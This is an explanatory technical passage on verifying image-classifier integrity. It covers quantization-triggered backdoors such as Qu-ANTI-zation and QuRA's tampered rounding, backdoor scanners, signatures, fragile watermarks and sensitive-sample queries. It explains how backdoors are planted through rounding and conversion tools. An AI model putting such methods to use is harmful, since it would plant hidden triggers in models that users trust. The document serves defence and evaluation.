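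One set of weights can meet both demands because rounding magnifies small differences near a midpoint. With a step of 0.1, a weight of 0.349 becomes 0.3, while 0.351 becomes 0.4. Training can place many weights just past a midpoint so that their rounding errors all favour the target class. If these weights contribute to features that respond mainly to the trigger, rounding hardly affects the model's output on clean images.

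The method can also produce models that lose accuracy after conversion, either on every class or on a single class. The table shows results for ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10.

| Attacker's aim | Accuracy at 32 bits | Accuracy at 8 bits | Effect of 8-bit conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary model) | 93.6% | 93.6% | No loss of accuracy |
| Ruin every class | 93.2% | 10.0% | Accuracy falls to the level of guessing |
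| Ruin one class | 92.5% | 83.2% | Accuracy on that class falls from 98.9% to 0.0% |
| Plant a backdoor | 93.3% | 91.4% | Attack success rises from 11.3% to 99.2% |

A user who measured accuracy after the conversion would catch the two attacks that sharply reduce per-class accuracy, but could easily accept the backdoored model. The backdoor did not always activate at 8 bits. In a VGG16, its success rate rose only from 29.3% to 30.8% at 8 bits, but reached 96.2% at 4 bits.

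An attacker may not need access to the model. *Data Poisoning Quantization Backdoor Attack* (2024) describes a quantization backdoor that works through poisoned training images alone. Other kinds of compression can also activate a backdoor. Evans and Tanner trained a ResNet18 to respond to a trigger after low-rank compression, which replaces a weight matrix with a simpler approximation. Reducing the output layer's rank from 10 to 8 raised attack success from 10.0% to 98.4%, while clean accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 93.3%.

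#### Moving weights back across the midpoint

Backdoors that depend on rounding are fragile. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned all layers of a backdoored ResNet18 on a small set of clean images, attack success at 8 bits dropped to 11.0%. Another defence, from Li et al.'s *Nearest Is Not Dearest*, takes weights that matter to the backdoor but have little effect on clean accuracy and rounds them in the opposite direction from standard rounding.

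Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, adjust the weights before rounding:

$$w' = w - \alpha\,(Q(w) - w)$$

This correction moves each weight slightly in the direction opposite to its rounding error. With a step of 0.1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, a weight of 0.351 becomes 0.3461 and now rounds to 0.3 instead of 0.4. A weight of 0.39 becomes 0.389 and still rounds to 0.4. The correction therefore mainly changes the rounding of weights near a midpoint, which are the weights this kind of attack depends on.

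On a ResNet-18 that Yang and colleagues had prepared with the Qu-ANTI-zation attack, the correction reduced attack success at 8 bits from 98.24% to 0.43%. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 90.23% to 91.52%. Adding random noise to the weights instead left attack success at 25.61%. The comparison may overstate the correction's advantage, because the procedure picks the $\alpha$ with the lowest attack success among those that preserve accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success and would have to choose $\alpha$ by accuracy alone.

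### Backdoors made by the rounding itself

In *Qu-ANTI-zation*, the attacker tampers with the model, and the conversion software works as intended. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack, QuRA, that starts from a clean model and changes only how the conversion software rounds. The attacker might be a dishonest conversion service or someone who has tampered with an open-source tool.

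Every weight lies between two multiples of the step size, and the software can choose either one:

$$\hat{w} = s\left(\lfloor w/s \rfloor + r\right), \qquad r = 0 \text{ or } 1$$

The brackets $\lfloor\;\rfloor$ mean rounding down. In the four-weight example, normal rounding gives a logit of 5.0. Rounding the first three weights up, to 0.5, –0.1 and 0.3, gives 6.2. No weight moves by a full step, but the classifier labels the image "Stop" again.

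QuRA plants a backdoor by choosing how weights are rounded throughout the network. The tampered software first adjusts the pixels of a small trigger to suit the model. It then estimates, layer by layer, which rounding direction of each weight would help the backdoor and which would preserve the model's answers on clean images. If the two directions agree, it uses that direction. If they conflict, it uses the one that helps the backdoor for a small share of the weights and the one that preserves accuracy for the rest. The attack needs only a few hundred unlabelled images, which users often supply anyway to calibrate the conversion.

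The table compares the accuracy of normally quantized networks with that of networks quantized by QuRA.

| Network and data set | 4-bit accuracy, normal → QuRA | 4-bit attack success | 8-bit accuracy, normal → QuRA | 8-bit attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 91.60% → 91.37% | 87.77% | 92.10% → 88.94% | 35.10% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny-ImageNet | 53.01% → 53.42% | 78.48% | 53.40% → 20.48% | 95.25% |
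| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 90.32% → 89.68% | 99.87% | 91.13% → 90.49% | 61.31% |
| VGG-16, Tiny-ImageNet | 50.15% → 51.08% | 89.89% | 50.70% → 41.07% | 98.53% |
| Vision transformer, CIFAR-10 | 96.36% → 97.30% | 99.99% | 97.53% → 97.21% | 99.22% |
| Vision transformer, Tiny-ImageNet | 67.46% → 73.22% | 99.96% | 73.73% → 74.72% | 98.13% |

At 4 bits, four of the six backdoored networks were more accurate than the normally quantized ones, perhaps because QuRA also optimizes the rounding for clean images.

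The attack is weaker at 8 bits because the step is about 18 times smaller. On the ResNet-18, it either failed often or badly reduced accuracy, but it still worked on the transformer. Part of that success on Tiny-ImageNet comes from the trigger itself, which already worked on 30.89% of images in the unconverted transformer.

The attack's success depends heavily on which weights are chosen. When Chen and colleagues selected weights at random in the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, attack success at 4 bits was only 2.10%. When they used a trigger not fitted to the model, it was 3.27%.

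Someone who still has the original weights can look for this kind of tampering, as Chen and colleagues suggest. Rounding to the nearest multiple moves a weight by at most half a step, unless the weight lies outside the format's range. A larger move within that range means the software followed another rule. That rule may be legitimate, however, since some non-malicious tools and the defence by Li et al. also round certain weights away from the nearest multiple.

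### Scanning before and after quantization

A backdoor scanner checks a model for signs of a trigger without knowing what the trigger looks like. Researchers mostly test scanners on full-precision models, although many users deploy quantized ones. Pandey and Ye (2025) tested five detection methods on both kinds of model in *Quantization Blindspots*. They trained two ResNet-18 networks, one on CIFAR-10 and one on German traffic signs, each with a white square as the trigger.

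| Storage | Detections | Attack success, CIFAR-10 | Attack success, traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 2 of 10 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 8-bit | 0 of 10 | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| 4-bit (simulated) | 1 of 10 | 91.0% | 99.3% |

All three detections came from Neural Cleanse, which looks for the smallest pattern that makes a model assign any image to a given class. If one class needs an unusually small pattern, the method reports a likely backdoor. In the full-precision CIFAR-10 network, the pattern size was 215.6 for the target class and the median was 282.1. In the 8-bit network, the size was 27.9 for every class, so no class stood out.

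The fall from two detections to none came from a single scanner, because the other four methods had already missed both backdoors at full precision. The experiment covers only one kind of attack and one architecture. Pandey and Ye used standard settings for the scanners and note that careful tuning might recover some detections.

The software they used raises further doubts about the 8-bit result. They converted the networks with PyTorch's dynamic quantization, which doesn't support convolutional layers, according to PyTorch's documentation. So probably only the output layer, which holds at most about 0.2% of each network's weights, was converted to 8 bits. That would explain why neither accuracy nor attack success changed.

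Neural Cleanse also needs gradients to adjust its pattern, but PyTorch's quantized operations support only the forward pass, from image to answer. One might expect identical pattern sizes for all classes if the scanner received no useful gradients from the network. The failure may therefore have come from the software rather than from any effect of rounding on the backdoor. In the 4-bit simulation, Pandey and Ye rounded every layer's weights but stored the results as 32-bit numbers, which kept gradients available, and Neural Cleanse still found the backdoor in the traffic-sign network.

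There is better evidence that ordinary backdoors survive quantization. In a ResNet18 that Hong and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10, a standard backdoor worked on 98.3% of triggered images at full precision and 97.5% at 8 bits.

Pandey and Ye recommend scanning a model before quantizing it. This makes sense for an ordinary backdoor, but the scan can miss a backdoor that appears only after quantization. A user can also scan the quantized model by first multiplying its stored integers by their step sizes. This produces an ordinary 32-bit model with the rounded weights, which scanners that need gradients can analyze.

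### Approving the converted model

A legitimate conversion rewrites the weight file as thoroughly as many attacks do. The new file has a different hash, so a check that accepts only the original will reject it. Exempting converted models from the check would let a backdoored one through. The owner therefore has to approve every version in use, for example a 32-bit model for servers and an 8-bit one for phones, and record a separate reference value for each. Checks that query the model need new references too. According to He and colleagues, their sensitive-sample method can't distinguish a malicious change from an authorized update, so the customer has to make new samples after every update.

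As with a fine-tuned model, the owner needs to test the converted model separately, including its accuracy on each class, and scan it for backdoors. If another company converted the model, the owner can also repeat the conversion from the approved weights, using a trusted copy of the same software and the same settings. Rounding to the nearest multiple is deterministic, so the stored numbers should match one by one. A mismatch could reveal QuRA or a host that converted a different model. But even if all the numbers match, the model could still contain a backdoor like the one Hong and colleagues built, because ordinary rounding activates it.

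## Detecting changes with access to the weights

An owner who can read the deployed weights can compare them with the approved version. Keeping a full second copy for this is safe but takes a lot of storage, so most schemes use something smaller, either a hash or digital signature stored with the model or a fragile watermark embedded in it. None of these methods works on a remote service that doesn't expose its weights.

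### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes long, even for the 44-megabyte file of a ResNet18 with 32-bit weights. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of the file gives a hash that looks unrelated. Two different files could in principle share a hash, but nobody knows a practical way to find such a pair for SHA-256.

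The check is only as reliable as the reference hash. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, points out that matching a recorded hash shows that a file hasn't changed since someone recorded the hash, but not that it was ever the right file. An attacker who breaks into a download site can replace both the model and the hash printed next to it.

A digital signature deals with this by using two keys. The publisher keeps a private key secret and gives everyone the matching public key. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and data sets, describes signing as two steps, in which the software first hashes the content and then signs the hash:

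$$h = H(\text{file}), \qquad s = \text{Sign}_{\text{private}}(h)$$

The customer hashes the downloaded file and uses the public key to check that $s$ belongs to that hash. Altering the file changes $h$, and an attacker without the private key can't produce a valid signature for the new value. This check therefore detects every change to the signed file, whatever its effect on the predictions.

A model usually consists of several files. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry coalition for AI security, recommends listing the hash of every file in a manifest and signing the manifest. For very large files, the publisher can hash portions separately. CoSAI advises customers to check the signature right after downloading and again just before the program loads the model into memory, but neither check detects a bit that flips after loading.

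Signatures shift the risk to the keys, accounts and signing tools behind them. Nesbitt (2026) notes in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that if a package registry signs whatever its users upload, a release uploaded with a stolen access token gets the same signature as a genuine one. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw in Sigstore, a widely used signing system, that let an attacker turn one stolen login token into permanent signing access.

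### DeepiSign: a secret in the wavelet coefficients

In *DeepiSign*, Abuadbba and colleagues hide the reference inside the weights. They treat each hidden layer separately.

1. They rearrange the layer's weights into a flat table. A layer of 3 × 3 × 256 × 512 weights, for example, becomes a table of 4,608 by 256.
2. They apply a wavelet transform, which rewrites the numbers as coefficients in 32 bands. Bands 1 to 16 hold the coarse pattern of the weights, and the team leaves them alone. Bands 17 to 32 hold fine detail, which matters less for rebuilding the weights.
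3. They prepare a secret, a string of information about the model, and compute its SHA-256 hash. They then merge the two into one sequence of bits.
4. A secret vector of 256 random values determines which detail coefficients carry the bits, and in what order.
5. They turn each chosen coefficient into a positive whole number, replace its last two binary digits with two bits of the secret and undo the scaling.
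6. They reverse the wavelet transform and put the slightly altered weights back into the network.

Suppose a coefficient is 0.1234. Adding 1 and multiplying by 10,000 gives 11,234, whose last two binary digits are 10. To hide the bits 01, the software changes the number to 11,233, which makes the coefficient 0.1233. Replacing two bits changes a coefficient by at most 0.0003. The paper's classifiers had the same accuracy, to two decimal places, with and without this watermark.

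To check a model, the verifier repeats the transform, reads the bits in the secret order, and separates the string from its hash. If hashing the string gives the embedded hash, the model passes.

| Test | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Input poisoning | 48–61% | 52–61% | 46–63% |
| Fine-tuning | 54–65% | 57–71% | 61–71% |
| Exchange of two classes | Hash mismatch | Hash mismatch | No hashes shown |

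The percentages are bit error rates. The model failed the check after every poisoning and fine-tuning run, on all four architectures tested. But the highest rates are odd. The team hid 8,192 bits in each layer, so if retraining had randomized them, the error rate would nearly always be within 2 points of 50%. A rate of 71% means that the bits tended to be reversed, which the paper doesn't explain, and it is no stronger evidence of tampering than 50%.

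The class exchange left the deep layers unchanged, so the hidden bits should all have read back correctly. The attack was instead detected by comparing a hash of the output classes, stored in the hidden layers, with a new hash of the classes in the altered model. The watermark only stored an ordinary hash, and a hash of the same classes in a signed file would have exposed the exchange equally well.

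The paper doesn't test changes to only a few weights, which the method might miss. The layer in the example above has about 1.18 million weights, and half of its wavelet coefficients, about 590,000, are in the detail bands. At two bits per coefficient, the 8,192 hidden bits occupy only 4,096 of these. Each coefficient depends mainly on weights near one position, so changing a single weight might not affect any hidden bit. Retraining changes nearly every weight, so it is very unlikely to leave all the hidden bits intact.

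### DeepiSign-G: spreading each change over a block

The later scheme addresses this weakness by making each hidden bit depend on many weights. In *DeepiSign-G*, Abuadbba and colleagues put all the network's weights into one list, shuffle it with a secret key and cut it into blocks of up to 2,048 weights, so each block mixes weights from all over the network.

They then apply the Walsh-Hadamard transform to each block. Every coefficient in this transform is a sum of all the weights in the block, some with a plus sign and some with a minus sign, divided by the square root of the block size. For a block of four weights,

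$$\begin{pmatrix} y_1\\ y_2\\ y_3\\ y_4\end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&1\\ 1&-1&1&-1\\ 1&1&-1&-1\\ 1&-1&-1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} w_1\\ w_2\\ w_3\\ w_4\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights 0.3, 0.1, –0.2 and 0.2 give the coefficients 0.2, –0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If someone raises the second weight from 0.1 to 0.2, all four coefficients move by 0.05, to 0.25, –0.15, 0.25 and 0.25. In a block of 2,048 weights, a change of $\varepsilon$ in one weight moves every coefficient by $\varepsilon/\sqrt{2048}$, or about $\varepsilon/45$.

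The software then uses the key to pick about 1% of the coefficients across the model. It multiplies the coefficients by a power of ten, rounds them to whole numbers and writes one bit of the message into one of the last four binary digits of each chosen number. The message can hold details such as the vendor's name and a hash of the training data, followed by the message's own hash. The software then reverses the transform and puts the weights back in order.

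| Change | Network | Predictions after the change | Bit error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan retraining, one batch | VGG-Face | 1.50% of triggered faces assigned to the target | 48.90% |
| Trojan retraining, five epochs | VGG-Face | 79.80% assigned to the target | 49.72% |
| Swapped labels, one batch | ResNet18 | No signs exchanged | 40.56% |
| Swapped labels, five epochs | ResNet18 | About 99% of both signs exchanged | 50.37% |
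| "Stop" weights set to zero | ResNet18 | Stop signs misclassified (no rate given) | 4.34% |
| Backdoor in a text classifier, one batch | LSTM | 28.41% success, up from 22.67% before | 28.24% |
| Backdoor in a text classifier, full retraining | LSTM | 99.38% success | 49.58% |

The two attacks that retrain the image classifier scrambled much of the watermark after a single batch, before the classifier had learned the wrong behaviour.

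### Predicting the error rate

Simple arithmetic reproduces most of the remaining results. About 11 million weights in blocks of 2,048 make roughly 5,370 blocks. Hiding a bit in 1% of the coefficients gives about 110,000 bits, or 20 per block. A large change to one weight disturbs all the coefficients in its block, including the 20 or so that carry bits. Since a disturbed bit has about an even chance of coming back right, about 10 of them flip:

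$$\frac{10}{110{,}000} \approx 0.009\%$$

Abuadbba and colleagues report 0.0099% for their smallest test, which corresponds to about 11 wrong bits.

If an attacker changes a share $f$ of all the weights at random, a block escapes with probability $(1-f)^{2048}$, which is close to $e^{-2048f}$. Half the bits in the other blocks flip, so the expected bit error rate is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - e^{-2048 f}\right)$$

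| Share of weights changed | Predicted | ResNet18, reported | DenseNet161, reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001% | 0.010% | 0.0099% | 0.0084% |
| 0.0001% | 0.10% | 0.11% | 0.095% |
| 0.001% | 1.0% | 0.93% | 8.99% |
| 0.01% | 9.3% | 9.32% | 43.13% |
| 0.1% | 43.6% | 43.82% | 49.79% |
| 1% | 50.0% | 49.98% | 50.26% |

The ResNet18 figures follow the formula closely. The DenseNet161 figures follow it for two rows, but from 0.001% onwards they match what the formula gives for ten times as many changed weights as the table states. Someone probably skipped a step in the experiment or mislabelled the rows.

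The formula also explains the low error rate for the disabled "Stop" class. The 512 zeroed weights are next to each other in the output layer, but the shuffling scatters them over the blocks. About 9% of blocks receive at least one, so the formula predicts an error rate of about 4.5%, close to the reported 4.34%.

The owner should treat any wrong bit as an alarm, because even a successful attack can produce a low rate of wrong bits. Disabling a class gave a rate of 4.34%, whereas a batch of swapped labels that had not yet made the classifier exchange any signs gave 40.56%.

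#### Changes that could slip through

Detection isn't certain. The key places the bits at random, so some blocks contain fewer than 20, and the disturbed bits may all happen to read back correctly. If each coefficient carries a bit with probability 1% and each disturbed bit flips half the time, the chance that a large change to one weight goes unnoticed is

$$(1 - 0.005)^{2048} \approx 0.000035$$

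or about 1 in 29,000. The chance is negligible if the change affects many blocks.

The watermark is more likely to miss very small changes. In an example in *DeepiSign-G*, the software multiplies the coefficients by $10^7$ before rounding. A coefficient then has to move by 0.00000005 to round to a different whole number, which requires a change of about 0.0000023 in a single weight. A 32-bit weight near 0.02 can change by as little as 0.000000002, which the watermark would miss but a hash would detect.

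The result after one batch of swapped labels may reflect the same limit. Training normally changes nearly all the weights, so almost every block should be affected and the error rate should be close to 50%. It was 40.56%, perhaps because the first update was too small to scramble all four binary digits that can carry a bit. A change this small to one weight would almost never alter a prediction, but missing it means the watermark doesn't detect every modification, although *DeepiSign-G* says it should.

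### What the attack tests add

Any retraining breaks the watermark, so the trojan test and the swapped-label test give almost the same information about it, although they produce very different classifiers. The tests show why an owner might want such a check, since a classifier's predictions can look normal even when its watermark is already broken.

The zeroed class and the random noise are harder tests, because they change few weights. Other useful tests would be the smallest possible change to one weight, changes to each layer in turn, and repeated, harmless saving and loading. Abuadbba and colleagues warn that rounding with too little precision could corrupt the watermark of an untouched model, but they do not report a false alarm rate. The unaltered watermarked model passed in each of their experiments.

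Neither paper reports an attack by someone who knows how the scheme works and tries to preserve the mark. *DeepiSign* instead argues that an attacker would have to search $2^{256}$ scrambling vectors, and it counts about $8 \times 10^{194}$ arrangements of the coefficients in one layer. Guessing is therefore hopeless, but an attacker may have other options, such as stealing the secret.

*DeepiSign-G* uses a key to choose where to hide the watermark. Its discussion mentions a 256-bit AES key, but the test software scrambled the positions with a Mersenne Twister, a random-number generator not designed for security. The authors note that a more sophisticated algorithm could replace it. Because no experiment tested an informed attacker, the bit error rates show only how well the schemes detect changes made by people who ignore the watermark. Research on ownership watermarks already considers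 more determined attackers. For example, *Hashed Watermark as a Filter* (2025) studies those who forge an owner's mark or overwrite it with their own.

### Watermark or signature

Abuadbba and colleagues give three reasons for preferring a watermark to a separate signature. Someone may lose or deliberately remove the signature, and the customer then can't tell whether the model is intact. Signatures for many models need storage and perhaps certificate authorities. A watermark can also carry information about the model's origin inside the model.

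The risk that a signature is deleted or lost is a weak argument against using one. A program can refuse to run any model without a valid signature, so an attacker gains no more by deleting the signature than by damaging a watermark. A customer who loses the signature can ask the publisher for another copy, because it isn't secret.

On balance, storage requirements favor signatures over watermarks. A customer can check all of a publisher's models with one public key, and an attacker who copies that key can't sign anything with it. Reading a watermark requires a secret key, and because *DeepiSign-G* runs the check on the customer's side, the customer's system must hold that key. The same key locates the bits for writing, so an attacker who stole it could put a valid mark on an altered model. This is a serious gap because Abuadbba and colleagues include break-ins on the customer's side in their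 threat model. Signatures do need a trustworthy way to distribute public keys, which takes effort to set up.

Metadata embedded in the weights stays with the model even if someone copies the weights without the accompanying files. But it becomes unreadable as soon as someone retrains the model, which is when an investigator would most want to trace the model's history. A signed manifest can hold the same information and remains readable after retraining, as long as it isn't lost. CoSAI recommends extending the record with a new signature after fine-tuning or quantization.

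A watermark also survives conversion to another file format that preserves every weight exactly, but the hash of the whole file changes. The publisher can avoid this by hashing the weight values in a fixed order instead.

*A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) lists several watermarks that can also show where the weights have changed, and two that can repair some of the damage. Hashes can locate changes too. An owner could hash each block of 2,048 neighbouring weights, which for a ResNet18 takes about 5,370 hashes, or 172 kilobytes, and then build a hash tree by combining the hashes in pairs repeatedly until only one, the root, remains. The owner signs only the root, and anyone can check one block against it with 13 further hashes. A mismatch narrows the change down to 2,048 adjacent weights, whereas the 2,048 weights in a *DeepiSign-G* block are scattered over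 the network. To repair the damage, the owner can restore a backup.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that watermarks that need access to the weights should be better compared with cryptographic methods. Neither *DeepiSign* paper makes this comparison. On the evidence so far, a signature is the stronger choice wherever the checker can read the file. A watermark is a reasonable supplement if the accompanying files are likely to get lost.

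### Model signing in 2025 and 2026

For a long time, most public models had no signature, and some had no hash either. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning Systems* (2019) found 22 models without a hash in the Caffe Model Zoo, which included popular image classifiers. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) searched Hugging Face, a large public model hub, for signed commits, which are repository changes signed by their author. It found them in only 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%).

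Common tools for signing models arrived in 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March of that year. In April, *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the release of free software for signing and checking models of any format and size. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the signing format, which became a specification in June. The format keeps the signature in a separate file, so publishers don't have to alter the model or adapt each model format. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the project, also describes work on secure model sharing at Kaggle, Google's hub for data sets and models.

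NVIDIA's instructions use the vision model DashCamNet as an example. The customer downloads a particular pruned version of the model, a signature that covers only that version, and NVIDIA's public certificate, and the software checks them against each other.

Signing is inconsistent outside such catalogues. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026), publishers on open hubs rarely sign a whole release, and signing only the weights leaves the other files open to change. For an image classifier, those files may include the list of class names. If someone swaps two names, a signature on the weights stays valid and *DeepiSign-G* finds no errors, but checking a signature over all the files would reveal the change.

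Quantization creates another gap because a publisher may sign the full-precision weights, but someone else often makes the compressed file that users run. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, studied popular models in GGUF, a file format mostly used to run compressed language models on personal computers. Whoever makes the compressed file can produce a valid signature for it whether or not it contains a backdoor, so a user who wants to link the file to the original weights has to repeat the conversion and compare the results.

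None of the 198 repositories in the sample recorded enough information to repeat the conversion exactly. No file or description gave the full software environment, and small differences in how a processor rounds intermediate results can change the stored weights. When the team worked out two missing settings for four of the repositories, they reproduced seven of eight compressed files exactly on one type of processor. Missing records therefore explain the result more than any basic obstacle does. Owners of image classifiers who plan to verify a conversion by repeating it should record the compiler, its settings and the step sizes.

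### Altered models on public hubs

Reports of "malicious models" often concern code in the model file rather than the weights. Some file formats, such as Python's pickle, can run code when a user opens the file. An attacker can add code that steals passwords and leave every weight unchanged, so the classifier still works normally. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, examined the use of such formats on Hugging Face and built working examples to show that attackers could exploit them. Their results establish that many models are potentially vulnerable, but not that anyone has attacked them.

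*Position*, a 2025 paper on the supply chain for machine-learning models, states that attackers have already exploited some of the supply chain's risks. One risk it describes is that an attacker could replace a model with malware. A file format that stores only numbers prevents this kind of attack but does not protect against altered weights.

Most of the evidence on altered weights comes from demonstrations in which researchers, including Gu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues, planted backdoors in their own copies of models. The closest examples outside these demonstrations are the backdoors found in popular open models, but those were unintentional. These sources don't establish that anyone has secretly altered an image classifier on a public hub to harm its users.

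That is weak evidence that such attacks are rare. A scanner can recognise suspicious code in a file, but altered weights are just different numbers, and without a signed original there is nothing to compare them with. Attackers may also prefer code because it gives them control of the victim's computer, while a backdoored classifier only lets them cause wrong answers. This distinction is less clear for models that write and run programs. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, discuss how poisoned training data and poisoned models can lead coding agents to run malicious code. An image classifier returns only a class, so its weights can't do this by themselves.

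### Backdoors present before approval

All these checks compare a model with an approved reference, so they cannot find a backdoor that was present before approval, whether it came from poisoned images, a dishonest training company or an insider. Google (2025) states the corresponding assumption for model signing, that the training infrastructure is trustworthy.

CoSAI recommends signing a model as soon as training ends, because an insider could alter it before publication. In *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, Berghoff (2020) proposes recording the training itself. The developer puts the starting weights, the training settings, hashes of the training images and the order of their use into a hash tree, and signs the root. A verifier can then repeat the training and check whether it produces the same weights.

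Repeating everything is expensive, so the verifier may check only a sample of the stages between saved versions of the model. Suppose that there are 2,500 stages, the developer has falsified 5 of them and the verifier checks 50 at random. The chance of missing all 5 is about

$$\left(1 - \frac{5}{2500}\right)^{50} \approx 90\%$$

Even repeating the training in full shows only that the developer used the stated data. If the data included stop signs with a yellow square and a false label, the repeated training would reproduce the backdoor exactly. Berghoff therefore treats the search for poisoned data as a separate task, and notes that existing methods are not yet reliable against sophisticated attacks. An owner has to search the data for poisoned examples and test the model for triggers before signing it.

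## Detecting changes by querying the model

A customer whose classifier runs in someone else's cloud usually has to check it for changes by sending images to the service and comparing its answers with those of a trusted copy. The customer usually can't use the hashes and embedded watermarks described in the previous section. Asking the host for a hash doesn't help because, as He and colleagues point out, a dishonest host can return the original model's hash while serving a different model.

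Ordinary test images rarely reveal that a classifier has been altered, because most have a wide margin and keep their label after a small change to the weights. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) measured how often labels changed in 270 altered classifiers. Fine-tuning only the output layer changed the labels of 0.24% of ordinary images. At that rate, a customer needs about 1,250 images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one changed label.

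### Sensitive samples

He and colleagues instead construct images whose answers change easily. For a small change $\Delta\theta$ in the weights, the output changes approximately in a straight line:

$$f(\theta+\Delta\theta,\,x) \approx f(\theta,\,x) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}\,\Delta\theta$$

Here $f$ gives the class probabilities, and $\partial f/\partial\theta$ contains one slope for every pair of class and weight. The customer doesn't know $\Delta\theta$ but can choose an image for which the slopes are large:

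$$v = \arg\max_x \left\lVert \frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta} \right\rVert^2 \qquad \text{with } \lVert x - v_0 \rVert \le \epsilon$$

The squared norm is the sum of the squares of all the slopes. The search starts from a real photograph $v_0$ and adjusts its pixels step by step to increase this sum, keeping them valid and close to the original. He et al. call the result a sensitive sample.

If $\Delta\theta$ has a random direction, the expected squared change in the output is proportional to this norm. An attacker's change isn't random, so a large norm makes a visible change in the output likely but doesn't guarantee it. He et al. include only the slopes for the last layer's weights, because they consider existing attacks unable to avoid changing those weights. A bit flip in an earlier layer is an exception because it leaves those weights unchanged, but it may still change the output by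 altering the features that reach the last layer.

#### A one-layer example

Take a classifier with two pixels, two classes and no biases. The logit for "Stop" is $4x_1$ and the logit for "Speed limit 80" is $3x_2$. If $p$ is the probability of "Stop", each slope is $p(1-p)$ times a pixel value, with a plus or minus sign, and the sum of their squares is

$$4\,p^2(1-p)^2\,(x_1^2+x_2^2)$$

This is large for bright images on which the two classes are nearly tied. Suppose an attacker lowers the weight of 4 to 3.8.

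| Image | Pixels | Logits before (Stop, 80) | Sum of squared slopes | Logits after | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9, 0.2 | 3.6, 0.6 | 0.007 | 3.42, 0.6 | Stop |
| Sensitive | 0.7, 0.9 | 2.8, 2.7 | 0.32 | 2.66, 2.7 | Speed limit 80 |

With only two pixels, the sensitive image has to look quite different from the ordinary one. In a photograph, thousands of pixels can each contribute a small part of the shift. When He and colleagues made samples for a one-layer face classifier, the images became brighter and many pixels reached their maximum value, as the formula predicts.

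If the attacker raised the weight to 4.2 instead, the sensitive image's logits would be 2.94 and 2.7, and the model would still answer "Stop". An image's label can expose a shift in only one direction, so customers normally need several samples.

### Choosing samples that cover the neurons

If a sample leaves a neuron inactive, it can't reveal changes to the weights leading out of that neuron. He et al. therefore generate 100 samples and pick a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. At each step, they add the sample that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

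For the face classifier VGG-Face, ten samples covered 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons in the layer (80.5%). An edit only to weights leading out of the other 800 would change none of the ten answers. This is a serious weakness against backdoors that rely on a feature inactive on clean images, such as the single-weight backdoor. A sample exposes such an edit only if it activates that feature, and a slightly altered photograph may not.

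*TamperNN* (2019) describes a more general limit, which is that anyone who sees only labels cannot distinguish two models with the same decision boundaries and the same class in each region. An attacker who wants to cause wrong answers has to change the model's labels for some images, but the customer may never send any of those images.

### Detection rates from labels alone

He et al. count an alteration as detected if the altered model labels at least one sample differently from the original model. The table shows the results for services that return only the top class.

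| Altered model | 1 sample | 2 samples | 3 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trojaned face classifier | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |
| "Stop" misread as any other class | 87.68% | 99.97% | 99.99% | 100% |
| "Stop" misread as "Speed limit 100" | 97.90% | 99.97% | 100% | 100% |
| 8-bit compression | 50.29% | 84.68% | 95.23% | 99.14% |

Choosing sensitive samples by neuron coverage improves detection. In the any-class attack, two sensitive samples picked at random detected the change 92.9% of the time. Under compression, the pair chosen by coverage detected the change 84.68% of the time, compared with about 75% expected from two independent samples that each detect it half the time.

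Querying the model with two ordinary images detected the any-class attack only 10.6% of the time. That is about 5.4% per image, more than twice the share of stop signs in the benchmark's test set. Unless the validation images included a larger share of stop signs, the retraining probably changed the model's predictions for other signs too.

He and colleagues repeated the draw 10,000 times, but they list only one altered network for each attack. The percentages therefore mainly show how detection varies with the samples the customer draws, and give little information about how it varies between attackers. In a broader test, they added random noise to the weights of the one-layer face classifier. Changing 1% of the weights was enough for a detection rate above 95%.

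#### More detailed answers

When the service returned the top three classes, a single sample detected all four alterations every time, because the second and third classes can change even if the first doesn't. Probabilities can also reveal a shift that doesn't change the label. In the one-layer example, raising the weight to 4.2 moves the probability of "Stop" from 52% to 56%, but the label stays the same.

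Rounding limits this advantage. For the compressed model, one sample detected the change 54.07% of the time when the service gave every class's probability to one decimal place, and 71.21% of the time with two. Comparing only the top class's probability, rounded to two decimals, detected it 49.79% of the time, slightly less often than comparing labels, because most of these probabilities rounded to 100%. Comparing both the label and the probability detects at least as many changes as comparing the label alone.

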